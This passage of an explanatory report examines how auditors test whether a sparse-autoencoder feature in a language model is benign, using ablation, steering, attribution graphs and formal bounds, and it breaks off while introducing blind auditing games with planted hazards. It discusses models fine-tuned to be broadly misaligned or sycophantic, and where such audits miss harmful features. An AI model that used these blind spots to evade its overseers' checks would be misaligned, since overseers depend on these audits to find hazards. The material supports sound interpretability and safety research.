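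Computing time is another obstacle. Splitting took 408 seconds per target on the two-layer model. At that speed, running one estimate for each of 65,536 features in sequence would take about 310 days, and a 36-layer model would take much longer. Recombining activations took 1.33 seconds per target, or about a day for the whole dictionary.

An auditor could test with fairly little compute whether any of these methods works for features by hiding most of the data. F fires about once in 83,000 tokens, so a sample of 65,536 tokens contains less than one firing on average. The auditor could apply each method to a sample of that size and compare its estimate with the known rate. Repeating this for a few hundred features would show how often each method underestimates the rate. A good result would justify some trust in a method's estimates for features that fire once in a billion tokens, but the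 auditor could not check those estimates without a far larger sample.

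## Switching a feature off and on to measure its effects

An auditor who records when F fires can show that few hazardous outputs follow, but not whether F causes any of them. To find out, the auditor changes F's activation while the model runs and compares the outputs with and without the change. These experiments are easy to run, but their results are easy to misinterpret. Ablation switches F off where it would normally fire, and steering switches it on, usually where it would be inactive.

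### Three ways to switch F off

The auditor runs the model as far as layer 18, takes the activation x, and replaces it with

x′ = x + (v − f(x)) w

Here f(x) is F's activation, w is F's write direction, and v is the new value for F. The later layers then run on x′. In the toy dictionary with x = (2, 1, 2), feature 2 had an activation of 2.0 and the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), so setting v to zero gives x′ = (2, −0.2, 0.4).

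Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make the same edit in a different order. They change one feature's activation, decode the whole set, and add the reconstruction error back. An auditor who skipped the last step would measure the effect of the dictionary's reconstruction error along with the effect of F.

Zero ablation sets the feature's activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over some reference texts, and resampling sets it to its value on another text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most parts of a model. If an attention head's output is never near zero, zeroing it gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive for this reason, and the researchers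 had to keep more components to preserve performance when they used it.

This is less of a problem for F, which is zero on all but one token in 83,000. Its average over all tokens is also nearly zero, so zero and mean ablation give almost the same result. The average over F's firings alone is a poor baseline, because using it tests only whether the strength of a firing matters.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that an ablation's effect can depend heavily on the baseline, the value that replaces the original activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 2, in both cases removes the difference, and swapping the two values reverses it. On the true statement, setting it to zero moves it twice as far below the midpoint as swapping does. On the false statement, setting it to zero doubles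 its original distance from the midpoint, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove.

### Choosing prompts and an outcome

F must fire on the test prompts, which should ideally be a random sample of its 1,200 contexts. To measure the outcome named in the claim about F, the auditor can generate two replies to each prompt, one with F intact and one with F ablated, using the same random numbers for both. But if hazards are rare, nearly all pairs will contain none, so the auditor will learn little from each pair.

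The log-odds of a hazardous answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), is a more sensitive measure. The auditor can calculate it from p, the probability the model gives to a particular hazardous answer, even if the model would almost never produce that answer. But F might affect other hazardous answers differently.

The same change in log-odds also changes the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. An increase of 0.1 raises a 1% probability to 1.1%, but raises a 50% probability to 52.5%, which exceeds F's 1% limit. The auditor therefore has to convert the result back into probabilities before comparing it with the claim.

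### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

Suppose feature F raises the log-odds of a hazardous answer by 0.01 on average, with a standard error of 0.02. This result is not statistically significant, because a feature with no effect could easily produce it. With a standard error of 0.2, the same estimate would be even less significant. An ordinary significance test therefore makes F look more harmless when the experiment is less precise.

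In an equivalence test, the auditor starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is at least as large as some limit, and tries to rule this out. The auditor sets limits of ±0.1 in advance. One test must rule out effects of +0.1 or more, and another must rule out effects of −0.1 or less, each at the 5% level. As *REACT to NHST* (2023) explains, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, to lie entirely inside the limits.

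| Standard error | 90% interval for F's effect | Inside ±0.1? | Effect that an ordinary test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.023 to 0.043 | Yes | 0.056 |
| 0.2 | −0.32 to 0.34 | No | 0.56 |

The last column uses the rule in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) that the smallest detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors. With the larger standard error, F could raise the odds of a hazardous answer by 40% without the auditor being able to tell. Reducing the standard error from 0.2 to 0.02 takes about 100 times as many prompts.

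The auditor must choose the limits before seeing the data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest limit that its data support, and the same method would give F a limit of 0.043. That is useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* cautions that a limit derived from the data only shows which effects are excluded. The auditor must still decide whether the remaining effects are small enough to ignore, and will be tempted to say yes if they decide after seeing the data.

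Counting related prompts as independent measurements can make the standard error too small. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) set its limits in advance, and one null result met them when every measurement counted separately but not when related prompts counted as a cluster. The paper therefore drew only the weaker conclusion that it had found no significant effect.

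F would also fail if the auditor tested the whole dictionary. With the correction for 65,536 features, an estimate must be at least about 4.8 standard errors from each limit, and F's estimate is only 4.5 from the upper limit. About 15% more prompts would probably be enough for F to pass.

A more serious weakness is that the test limits only the average effect. Suppose the auditor tests 600 contexts. In six of them F raises the log-odds by 5, and in the other 594 it lowers them by 0.04. The average is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.02, as before, so F passes. But in those six contexts F multiplies the odds by about 148, which turns a 0.1% chance of a hazardous answer into 13%. The auditor should also look at the largest individual effects and count how many exceed a limit.

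### A cheap estimate from gradients

Ablating every feature in F's dictionary separately would take 65,536 extra runs for each prompt. Gradient attribution estimates all of these effects with one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to find out how each internal number affects the output. The pass gives a gradient g, which measures how quickly the log-odds change as each entry of x changes. Zero ablation adds −f(x)w to x, so the log-odds should change by about

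−f(x) (w · g)

If F's activation is 2 and w · g is 0.03, ablating F should lower the log-odds by about 0.06.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared predicted effects of ablating features with the measured effects in four language models, on simple tasks such as naming capitals and antonyms. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction 91% to 97% of the time, while the correlation between a feature's activity and the answer did so 17% to 35% of the time. The correlation's accuracy was below 50% partly because it used only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for features that fired only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

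In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the feature ranked first on a correlational measure barely changed this, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the difference but is not independent evidence for it.

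Gradient attribution assumes that a feature's effect grows linearly with its activation. For steering, Guo and colleagues found that this estimate worked well up to a feature's highest observed activation. At five times that level, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features. Gradient attribution is therefore reasonable for deciding which features to ablate first, but a small estimate is not enough to certify a feature as benign.

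### Features that never fire

Ablating F has no effect if F is inactive on the test prompts. Across fifty prompts of 500 tokens each (25,000 tokens in total), F has a 74% chance of never activating. The measured effect would then be zero on every prompt, so its standard error would also be zero and F would pass any equivalence test.

Bal studied how often this happens to features that look like good matches for a known concept. The test used a small synthetic model with eight dimensions and 32 concepts, of which training had kept 22. Bal trained two dictionaries of 128 features on this model, one well-trained and one deliberately degraded, and matched each of the 22 concepts to the feature with the closest write direction. Bal then presented each concept alone 500 times and ablated the matching feature.

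In the degraded dictionary, 17 of the 22 matching features never fired when their concept was present. In the well-trained one, 2 of 22 never fired, although their write directions matched with cosines above 0.9999.

Bal's abstract describes the 77% figure as a share of features that passed a cosine of 0.90, but the detailed results show that only one of the 17 did. When Bal retrained both dictionaries under stricter controls, 18 matches in the degraded one passed 0.90, and three of those (17%) never fired. The well-trained dictionary again had two. So 17% is a better estimate than 77% of how often a close match in a degraded dictionary is inert.

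These features can fail to fire for two reasons. A degraded dictionary may have a feature in the right place, but other features are repeatedly stronger, and only the strongest few can be active at once. In the well-trained dictionary, features failed to fire because pairs of opposite concepts share one feature. Better training does not fix this, since the dictionary already represents the shared direction accurately.

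Ablation does not reveal the silent concept in such a pair, but steering backwards along the shared feature produces it very selectively. Bal divided the change in the intended concept by the average change in the other concepts, and got ratios of 143 to 310 for the five features of this kind in the retrained dictionaries.

Bal also tried the method on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a match, even with the cosine requirement lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven features never fired. One in seven is consistent with a true rate of such features anywhere from under 1% to 58%. The synthetic results come from one training run per dictionary, so they show that inert matches exist but not how common they are in large language models.

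Bal's remedy is to report, next to every ablation result, how often the feature fired during the test. F's result should come only from prompts on which F fired, and finding more of these prompts may require searching for text that activates F.

### Two features that do the same job

Redundancy can also hide F's effect. Suppose either F or another feature, G, is enough to make the model write malware, and both fire on a test prompt. If we switch off only F, the model will still write malware because G is active.

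| F | G | Probability of malware |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 90% |
| Off | On | 90% |
| On | Off | 90% |
| Off | Off | 2% |

Ablating either feature alone changes nothing, but once G is off, ablating F lowers the probability by 88 percentage points.

Gradient attribution would miss this too. If the tendency to write malware depends on the smaller of 1 and f + g, and both activations are 1, slightly reducing either leaves the result at 1, so the gradient is zero for both features. Steering would reveal the problem, because switching F on in a prompt where neither feature fires would raise the probability from 2% to 90%. This is a good reason to test features by switching them on as well as off.

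Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report a possible real case of features whose effect appears only when they are suppressed together, in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They studied three features in Qwen3-1.7B related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three produced text with the right structure but meaningless contents, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". A strict detector found placeholders of this kind in 7 of 72 replies, and in none of the 360 replies produced while suppressing five other sets of three features.

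This result is weaker evidence of redundancy than it first appears. The experimenters suppressed features by subtracting a large fixed amount of each feature's write direction at every token, whether or not the feature was active. Suppressing all three also moved the activations nearly twice as far as suppressing one. When they compensated by doubling the strength for a single feature, 1 of 90 replies contained placeholders, and the confidence intervals for the two rates slightly overlap. The features seem to matter more together, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each were simply switched off.

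### Later layers that compensate

Researchers have often found self-repair in models: when they ablate one part, later parts make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described it in attention layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found it across several model families when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes it overcorrected.

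Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation comes from later components that always counteract an earlier one, in proportion to its signal, rather than from a reaction to the ablation. Ablating the earlier component removes the signal they were counteracting. They tested this on judgments of whether statements were true, by varying the signal of one or two important neurons in each of four models. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly linearly, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. This linearity is good evidence against a mechanism that switches on after ablation, but it comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer.

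Suppose F raises the log-odds of a hazardous answer by 1.0, and a later component cancels 0.95 of that increase. Ablating F changes the result by only 0.05, so F could pass the equivalence test. Passing would be correct, because the claim covers one fixed model, and F's net contribution in that model is small. But if retraining later weakens the opposing component, F's full effect could appear. The variation that Rushing and Nanda found suggests that the cancellation may also fail on particular prompts.

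### False alarms from steering too hard

Steering adds a chosen amount of F's write direction to the activation, and researchers often choose a very large amount. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes an example in which Templeton and colleagues set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its highest observed activation. Claude 3 Sonnet then answered a question about how best to reach a nearby shop with "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk".

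At high steering strengths, the auditor may be measuring damage to the model rather than the feature's normal effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature whose exemplars were about metaphysical questions. At the highest strength, 89% of the replies were word loops or nonsense. Philosophical words also almost disappeared from the replies, which an auditor could mistake for a meaningful effect. Automatic checks for broken text often miss milder damage. In some tests, the standard detector flagged nothing even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

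A hazardous answer from a damaged model is weak evidence about F, because damage from almost any direction might have stopped the model from refusing. Damage can also hide a hazard, since a model that produces nonsense can't write working malware. The auditor should compare F with random directions that distort the activations by the same amount. Random directions can also do damage. At high strength, they reduced the variety of words in Qwen3-1.7B's output by about a third.

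Testing a single strength can mislead even when the output shows no obvious damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that Gemma-2-2B included an AI disclaimer in 97% of its replies to introspective questions. Steering moderately against a feature labelled as an AI disclaimer reduced this to 61%, but it also made the model refer to itself as "we" in every reply, up from 6%. The text remained fluent, and nothing in the label suggested this effect. The auditor should test several strengths up to F's highest observed activation, and treat results from higher strengths only as leads to investigate.

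### OpenAI's search for the features behind misbehaviour

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used gradient attribution to find candidate features, then tested those candidates by steering. They could not steer with every feature because their dictionaries typically have 2 million.

The first model in one study had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The researchers collected 35 pairs of replies, each containing a misaligned and an aligned reply to the same prompt. For each feature, they estimated how much it had raised the probability of the misaligned reply compared with the aligned one. They then steered the model with the top 100 features and had GPT-5 grade the results. They did the same with 148 pairs for a second model, which sometimes validated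 users' beliefs inappropriately.

In both cases, more of these features could change the behaviour than of the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. These features also had a larger average effect. One feature ranked first in both studies, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

GPT-5 described this feature's exemplars as political argument and emotional public commentary, but it described the replies produced by steering the feature as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". An auditor who had read only the exemplars might have labeled the feature as political.

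Their formula differs from ordinary feature ablation in a way that could help with Bal's inert features. It estimates the effect of replacing everything along the feature's write direction with an average value, whether or not the feature fires. This would include a concept at the opposite end of the direction. It would also include anything that other features and the reconstruction error add along that direction, so the result would no longer be the effect of F alone.

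The study is good evidence that attribution can find features that cause bad behaviour, but it provides much less evidence about the features that attribution ranks low. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their results with the typical effects of random features, which does not show how many harmful features fall outside the top 100. Their method also needs examples of the bad behaviour, preferably produced by the model itself. The auditor has found no hazardous reply after any of F's firings, and so has nothing to compare the clean replies with.

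### How reliable steering is

The AxBench benchmark found that simple methods steered models better than autoencoder features did. Jørgensen and Hansen later reached a more favourable conclusion by choosing features with labelled data. Their steering worked almost as well as LoRA, which trains small add-on weights for the purpose, though prompting still worked better. Performance barely fell when they chose features only by what activated them, without checking their effect on outputs. This suggests that a good label often predicts a feature's effect. Even so, *Steering LLMs?* calls steering a form of "controlled damage".

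*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reproduced basic steering on Llama 3.1 but found the results sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that was fairly good at separating what the model knew about from what it did not, but steering with that feature alone did not bring the model's refusals any closer to matching its knowledge. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) adds that earlier work offers no way to predict which features will steer stably and with few side effects.

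If steering often fails with features whose meaning is clear, its failure with F is weak evidence that F is harmless. A hazardous answer when F is steered at its normal strength would be much more informative, especially if random directions of the same size did not produce one. It would still not refute the claim that F is benign, because F may never fire on prompts like those in the steering test. The auditor would have to find ordinary conversations in which F fires and check whether ablating it prevents the harm.

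## Arguing from the absence of causal paths to hazardous outputs

Ablation and steering measure F's effects only on the prompts that the auditor tries. An argument about causal paths could cover every prompt. If F has no causal path to a hazardous output, then F is benign whatever it means, so the auditor doesn't need a label for it.

The strict version of this argument almost never holds in a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer keeps a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the total and adds its own result. At the end, the model computes the logits by taking the dot product of the total with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. F's contribution enters the total at layer 18 and stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so all 18 later layers and the output can read it.

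F would have no direct effect on any logit only if its write direction were perpendicular to all of the roughly 100,000 token vectors. Those vectors almost certainly span all 4,096 dimensions, in which case no such direction exists. Attention heads can also copy F's contribution to later tokens, where it may affect the rest of the reply. The architecture rules out only effects on earlier layers and earlier tokens.

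An auditor who reports "no path" from F to malware must therefore mean something weaker, or must have proved a limit.

| Meaning of "no path" | What the auditor examines | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No connection in the architecture | The model's wiring | Nothing, but it almost never holds for a feature |
| Negligible weights | F's write direction and the read directions of later features | Small weights add up, and attention provides other routes |
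| Negligible attribution on tested prompts | F's estimated influence on each prompt | Other prompts differ, or the estimate omits a route |
| A proven upper bound | Every input in a stated set | Real inputs fall outside the set |

### Connections in the weights

The simplest measure of the connection between F and a later feature is the dot product of F's write direction and that feature's read direction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this a virtual weight. If the virtual weight is 0.1 and F's activation is 2, F adds about 0.2 to the later feature's encoder value, whatever the prompt.

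F has more than a million virtual weights, since each of the 18 later layers has 65,536 features, and hardly any will be exactly zero. If the directions were random, the largest weight in each layer would be about 0.07 by chance. Ameisen and colleagues call such accidental connections interference. In an 18-layer research model, they found that many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear relation to games. Even among the most extreme positive weights in the model, a significant proportion joined two features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens.

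Their remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often the two features fire together:

V × E[fg] / E[g]

Here f is the earlier feature's activation, g is the later feature's, and E is the average over tokens. The game feature's strongest connections made much more sense after this correction.

The correction is reasonable for explaining ordinary behaviour, but it removes the main advantage of using weights, which is that the result doesn't depend on a sample. Two features that never fired together in the sample now score zero, although an unusual prompt could activate both, and then the large weight between them would matter. A feature that always stops another from firing also scores zero, despite its strong effect.

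Virtual weights are easier to interpret on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues studied features active on two-digit addition problems, and most of the connections made arithmetical sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both feed into features for numbers ending in 5. But virtual weights leave out every route through attention, because the strength of those routes depends on the prompt.

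### How an attribution graph traces a prompt

An attribution graph traces one prompt at a time, which lets it include some of the routes through attention. Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

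1. They replace every MLP with the transcoder's features. The result is called the replacement model.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They freeze these patterns in the replacement model, along with the numbers that rescale the residual stream.
3. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. The replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
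4. They calculate an edge between each pair of connected nodes. Because everything except the features' own thresholds is now linear, the edges into a feature add up to its encoder value.
5. They prune the graph, removing the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output.

F belongs to a sparse autoencoder, so it would not appear in such a graph. The auditor could add it as an extra source, with an edge to each later feature t of

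f(x) (w · J rₜ)

where f(x) is F's activation, w is its write direction, rₜ is the later feature's read direction, and J describes how the frozen attention heads carry information between the two places.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic also experimented with attribution graphs as a tool for investigating specific behaviours while assessing the model. Explaining an observed behaviour is easier than showing that a feature has no causal path to a hazardous output.

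### How much of the model the graphs cover

Without the error nodes, the replacement model only roughly reproduces the original model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

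Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. One example graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, so 39% of the influence on its output began at error nodes. A graph for the same prompt, built with a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78.

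Later designs have improved these scores slightly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs and reports scores of 0.617 and 0.902 for the best, which lets the number of active features vary by layer. A version with the same total number of active features but a fixed number per layer scored 0.577 and 0.894. Even in the best design, more than a third of the influence still comes from error nodes.

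Error nodes make it particularly hard to show that a path is absent. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so if F affects the output by changing something the transcoder fails to capture, the graph contains no path from F. Error nodes are also common on the prompts that matter most. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt that requested malware in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and they could not determine what had activated the model's refusal features.

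Freezing attention also hides a feature's influence on where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not why it attended there. If F made the model attend to a password earlier in the conversation, a graph with frozen attention would show a path from the password to the output but none from F.

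The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress features that represent being unable to answer. F could suppress a refusal feature in the same way. The refusal feature would then be inactive and missing from the graph, so F would seem unconnected to the malware the model went on to write.

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by ablating every feature on 20 prompts. The rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Few pairs combined low influence with a large effect, which is encouraging because such pairs would make a claim of absence false. But the tests kept attention frozen, so they could not have detected influence through attention patterns. Agreement between the replacement model and the original also got worse over several layers, and F's effects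 pass through 18 layers.

### Small paths that add up

Suppose 10,000 paths lead from F to a hazardous answer, and each raises the answer's log-odds by 0.001. An auditor who ignores paths with effects below 0.01 will find none of them. Yet together they raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the answer's probability was one in a million, it would rise to about 2%.

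Real paths can also cancel. If half of these paths had the opposite sign, the total would be zero, and if the signs were random it would typically be about 0.1. The auditor has to add the paths before applying a cut-off.

Ameisen and colleagues do add them. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, A² covers all paths of two edges, A³ covers all paths of three, and the total is

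B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They rank nodes by their total influence on the output and keep those that account for about 80% of it. They then keep the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This is better than a cut-off for each path, because 10,000 small paths from one feature count together. But the nodes that they discard still hold about a fifth of the influence, and F could be one of them.

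These thresholds are a compromise to make graphs readable, and Ameisen and colleagues call them arbitrary. For one prompt, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% enlarged the graph from 55 nodes to 236. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image-generating model, uses the same defaults. To show that F has no influence, an auditor should check the unpruned graph.

Ablating features one at a time would not settle whether a causal path exists. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that ablating most cross-layer features individually had no effect, because the features are redundant. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when ablated.

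### Noninterference

In computer security, the claim that one part of a system can't affect another has a precise form called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with a second if removing all of the first group's commands would not change what the second group sees. This must hold for every possible sequence of commands, so testing a sample of sequences is not enough.

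For F, the equivalent claim is that, on every input, the probability of a hazardous output does not depend on F's value. The residual stream makes exact independence unrealistic, but an auditor could try to prove that changing F never changes the probability by more than a small amount.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something similar for image classifiers. They divide a network into a circuit (the parts that supposedly do a task) and the rest. They then use a verification program to prove that the circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full network's, whatever values the rest could take on a continuous range of inputs. If F were outside the circuit, the proof would bound F's effect without anyone having to know what F represents.

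For the circuit itself, the guarantee covers only a finite list of images, although the other parts can take infinitely many values. The tests used standard vision models from the verification literature, which are very different from a language model writing free text. Still, the comparison with ordinary testing is useful because it showed that circuits that looked right on sampled inputs could fail after extremely small changes.

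### Carrying a bound through two layers

The basic method of proving such a limit is interval arithmetic, in which the auditor follows a number's lowest and highest possible values through the network instead of a single value.

Suppose F's activation is between 0 and 2, and only two small layers remain after it. Each unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so it can shrink a change in that input but can't enlarge or reverse it. The units' other inputs are unknown but are the same with and without F. F connects directly to units 1 and 2 and to the output, but not to units 3 and 4.

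| Quantity | How F affects it | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.1 × F | 0 to 0.2 |
| Unit 2 | −0.05 × F | −0.1 to 0 |
| Unit 3 | 3 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Unit 4 | 2 × unit 1 + 4 × unit 2 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Log-odds of the hazardous answer | 0.5 × unit 3 − 0.5 × unit 4 + 0.02 × F | −0.3 to 0.54 |

F can raise the log-odds of the hazardous answer by at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.54, which multiplies the odds by 1.72. If the answer's probability without F is 1% or less, F can add at most 0.7 percentage points. These bounds hold for every input on which F's activation is between 0 and 2.

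But the bound is higher than any effect F could have. Unit 3 rises by 0.6 only if unit 2 doesn't change, and unit 4 falls by 0.4 only if unit 2 falls by 0.1, so both can't happen on the same input. Checking the possible combinations gives a true maximum of 0.34. Interval arithmetic gives a higher number because it treats units 3 and 4 as independent, although they depend on the same earlier units. If the bound loosened at this rate through F's 18 later layers, it would end up more than 60 times too high, and real layers have thousands of units instead of two.

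*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) reduces this problem by tracking how quantities depend on each other. Its method certifies that an attention head will keep attending to the same token when its inputs change slightly. In the first layer of a small model, the share of cases it certified was 7.5 to more than 40 percentage points higher than with a standard method that loses these dependencies.

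They scaled this up to GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), where they certified 41% of cases at about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples suggested that up to 91% might be certifiable. Their results across several layers are not fully proven, because they rely on an error term that was estimated by sampling and then increased by a safety factor, though 450 tests found no counterexamples.

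The bigger problem for an auditor is that the certificate covers so few inputs. The changes that Zhang and colleagues considered were typically 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificate doesn't cover changing even one word.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved results that cover every possible input, but only for tiny models. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention layer, no MLPs and 32-dimensional activations, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could check every one, and they wanted to know whether understanding the model would allow a shorter proof than checking them all.

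The models attend much more strongly to larger numbers and then copy the number they attend to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to simplify the calculation. Wherever the explanation left something unexplained, they assumed the values that would hurt the model's accuracy most. An auditor would likewise have to assume the worst case for an unlabeled feature.

| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Approximate number of calculations |
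|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Separate the model's main paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The last row shows the best average among the shorter proofs they tabulated. For some others, the guaranteed accuracy was below 0.001%.

Even the 95.3% result would be too weak for many audits. It allows for errors on about 790,000 inputs, while the real models made mistakes on about 13,000. It therefore could not rule out a hazard on 1% of inputs.

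The proofs became loose because small errors compounded. Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices that the model multiplies together. Each approximation was close, but assuming the errors combined in the worst way gave a total error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice.

A short proof requires a good explanation of everything that F's contribution passes through, which makes arguing from paths less appealing as a way to avoid explaining F. If half of the features in the later layers also lack working labels, the proof must use worst-case assumptions about them too.

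*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the process. It uses a crosscoder, a single dictionary that covers many layers at once, to construct a proof without a person having to explain each model by hand. If ε is the error bound after the previous layer, K is the most that the next layer can amplify an error, and d is the new error that the dictionary introduces, the next bound is

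Kε + d

If K were 2 in every layer, an error of 0.001 would grow to 262 after 18 layers, even if no layer added any error of its own. The paper applies the method to a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. It obtains meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model.

Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. This result suggests that researchers could train dictionaries partly to make proofs easier, although nobody has shown that this would be enough for a large language model.

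### When the argument is strong enough to use

The argument works best when little computation remains after the feature. Suppose F were in the residual stream after the last layer instead of at layer 18. Computations at later tokens couldn't use it, so each firing would directly affect only the choice of the next token. If F changed every logit by at most 0.14, it could change any token's log-probability by at most 0.28, because the other logits change too. It could therefore raise that token's probability by a factor of at most e^0.28, or about 1.32.

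The same factor limits the probability of a harmful reply, however long the reply is. Each reply begins with one of the possible next tokens, and F can affect what follows only through that token. If 1% of replies would be harmful without F, one firing could raise this to at most 1.32%. This holds only if the bound accounts for the final rescaling of the residual stream and the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. If the model always took the most likely token, even a tiny change could alter its choice.

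At layer 18, F can affect every later token through attention. Even if the auditor somehow proved that F changes the log-probability of each later token by at most 0.01, F could still greatly change the probability of a long reply. For a 2,000-token malware program, these changes could add up to 20, which would multiply the program's probability by almost 500 million.

Open-ended harms also have no fixed list of outputs. Working malware consists mostly of ordinary words and symbols, and there are countless ways to write it. A feature that makes an equals sign slightly more likely therefore has a path to malware as well as to harmless programs. If the auditor certifies only features with no such path, almost no feature that affects code will qualify.

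A narrow task avoids much of this difficulty. If a model only approves or rejects payments, the hazardous output might be a wrongful approval, and the auditor can bound F's effect on the difference between two logits. The inputs may also come from a short form with limited choices, so it is easier to define a set of inputs that covers real use.

Software outside the model can remove a path completely. If a program accepts only "approve" or "reject" from the model, the model can't deliver malware through it. That would be true even if F obviously represented malware, so it is evidence about the surrounding system, not about F.

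F is in the middle of a model that writes free text, so the auditor can't prove a useful bound with current methods. The best available result would be negligible attribution in the unpruned graphs for all 1,200 contexts where F fired. Even if the graphs missed nothing and the contexts were independent, by the rule of three F could still have a substantial path to harm in up to 0.25% of its firings.

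## Testing the audit itself on models with planted hazards

Suppose the hypothetical feature F has passed every test so far. How much this lowers the probability that F is harmful depends on how often harmful features also pass. Assume again that 1 feature in 10,000 is harmful, and that the audit passes nearly all harmless features. If it also passes 90% of harmful ones, the probability that F is harmful falls only to about 1 in 11,000. If it passes 1% of harmful ones, the probability falls to about 1 in a million.

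The auditor can't learn this rate from F, because nobody knows whether F is harmful. They need hazards already known to be present, called positive controls, as in drug trials.

### How a blind auditing game works

Researchers usually test audits with an auditing game, which has four steps:

1. One team trains a bad behaviour into some models and leaves others clean, or gives them only harmless quirks.
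2. A second team audits all the models without knowing which are which, with a fixed set of tools and a time limit.
3. The auditors commit to a verdict on each model.
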